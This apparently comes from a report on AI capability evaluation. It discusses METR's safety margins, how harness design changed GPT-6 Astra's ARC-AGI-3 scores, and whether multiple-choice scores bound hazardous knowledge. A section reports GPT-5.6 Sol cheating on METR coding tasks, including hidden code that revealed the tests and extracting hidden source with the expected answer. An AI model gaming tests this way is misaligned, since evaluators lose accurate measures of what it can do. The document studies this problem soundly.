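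Rerunning the tests corrects for the failures the evaluator noticed. METR's safety margin covers later improvements, and its size is a matter of judgment. A margin wide enough to cover every conceivable improvement would make nearly any model look dangerous, and METR (2024) designed its example protocol not to be overly conservative.

METR made a related allowance for abilities it had not yet seen when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating independently. METR found that the new model was an incremental development, with no critical change in its design, training incentives or the means available to it. The earlier judgment therefore covered some of the new model's unseen abilities,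 but it would stop being useful if a developer substantially changed its training methods.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model because of its safeguards. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's programming software. If the railfree version lacked the usual safeguards, as its name suggests, METR could check whether refusals were hiding an ability. The reasoning helps show whether the model failed because it didn't know what to do or because it knew but made a slip. METR had much more access than an ordinary customer gets, but OpenAI had to approve the published report, and METR (2026) cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

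### One model under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, measured how much the software around a model can change the model's score. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The software, called a harness, passes each game screen to the model, carries out the model's moves, and determines what the model can still see from earlier turns.

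ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from its earlier work. The Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

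OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in late July, reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a partial record. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also showed a large gain. Neither comparison gives separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction.

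By this report's definition, Astra's elicitation gap is 37.2 percentage points measured against the Standard harness at maximum effort, and 82.4 measured against the same harness at low effort. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When the effort level was the same, changing the harness changed the score by 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 at "high". The last row, for "none", is harder to interpret because Astra doesn't support that setting, according to OpenAI's developer guide, and yet it scored higher than "low" with the Standard harness.

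The gap is good evidence of latent ability. The weights were the same, and the Provider Adapter preserved work the model had already done but gave it no information about the games that it couldn't have found by playing. The Standard harness requires an additional skill, deciding what to write down. ARC Prize keeps this harness because it treats every company's models alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage under those conditions. The 62.7% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it seriously underestimates what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning.

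ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can make progress between models look much larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% had this problem. TNW itself had published the comparison without a warning. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

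### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ even more widely, for another reason. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

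GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's preliminary submission contained hidden code that revealed the tests the model would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

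| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

How evaluators mark cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. Without cheating, it solves three and fails three, and it cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those four attempts. If success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, the horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule, above 20 under the second and about 20 under the third.

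METR calculated all three figures from the same set of attempts, without giving the model a better prompt, more time or more training. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore reflects a disagreement about what the attempts show, not an elicitation gap. If the model read the expected answer from a hidden file, the attempt shows that it can find hidden files, but not whether it could have solved the task.

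Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the model cheated mainly where it couldn't find an honest solution, discarding those attempts also overstates the model's ability.

There could still be an elicitation gap. METR notes that the harness's prompts and the task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Fixing the bugs, clarifying the rules and rerunning the same tasks would show how many the model can solve without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models relied on benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in capabilities.

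### Whether multiple-choice scores set a ceiling

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities and applies it to twelve commercial models, mainly on chemical and biological risks. It measures hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions and calls the result an upper bound on what the model could recall without seeing any options.

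The idea is reasonable, since recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it, and guessing adds some correct answers. But it needs an assumption. Let r be the share of questions whose answer the model can recall unaided, m the share of those on which it then picks the matching option, and g its success rate on the remaining questions. Then

multiple-choice accuracy = r × m + (1 − r) × g.

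Suppose a model can recall a fraction r of the answers, selects the correct option for a fraction m of those, and guesses on the remaining questions with success rate g. Its multiple-choice accuracy is at least r only if (1 − r) × g ≥ r × (1 − m), meaning that correct guesses must make up for the recalled answers it fails to select. If the model can recall 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, guessing adds 10 points, so it can fail to select up to a sixth of the recalled answers. If it can recall 95%, guessing adds only 1.25 points, and failing to select 2% of the recalled answers loses 1.9. The assumption that accuracy is at least r is therefore least secure for the most knowledgeable models.

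Leading commercial models seldom have trouble answering multiple-choice questions by letter, but they may refuse questions on hazardous topics. If a model refuses a four-option question about a toxin but answers an open question worded differently, its multiple-choice score would understate what it can recall. The test also covers only the knowledge its writers thought to ask about.

Jin and colleagues go further and say that the measure bounds what an attacker can extract by asking, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. One score in one format doesn't establish that bound, because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and not in another, as Faghih and colleagues found, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Jin and colleagues also report knowledge as an ability estimate from item response theory, a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty.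 The estimate ranks models, but it isn't a percentage, so it can't set a limit on the share of facts recalled.

### Testing likelihood on a commercial model

Neither the ARC-AGI-3 results nor METR's time horizons could be used to test whether likelihood predicts performance, even with full access to token probabilities. Many different sequences of actions can succeed in a game or a long programming task, so the likelihood of any one of them would mostly reflect whether the model tends to take that approach.

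Short questions are more suitable, and some commercial models still allow a limited experiment with them. An evaluator could give GPT-6 Luna new multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched off and record the probability of the correct letter wherever the API returns it. The evaluator would then switch reasoning on and check whether the model mainly corrected wrong answers where the correct letter had already been fairly probable. Because questions differ in difficulty, the evaluator would also need to use a second model to check that those questions weren't simply easier.

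Such an experiment would measure only the gain from reasoning, not how much fine-tuning could add. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat it on Astra, because Astra doesn't return probabilities or let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI has the weights, so it could score any text, fine-tune the model and compare the scores with the fine-tuned model's performance. It could do this for dangerous abilities too, where a forecast would be most useful.
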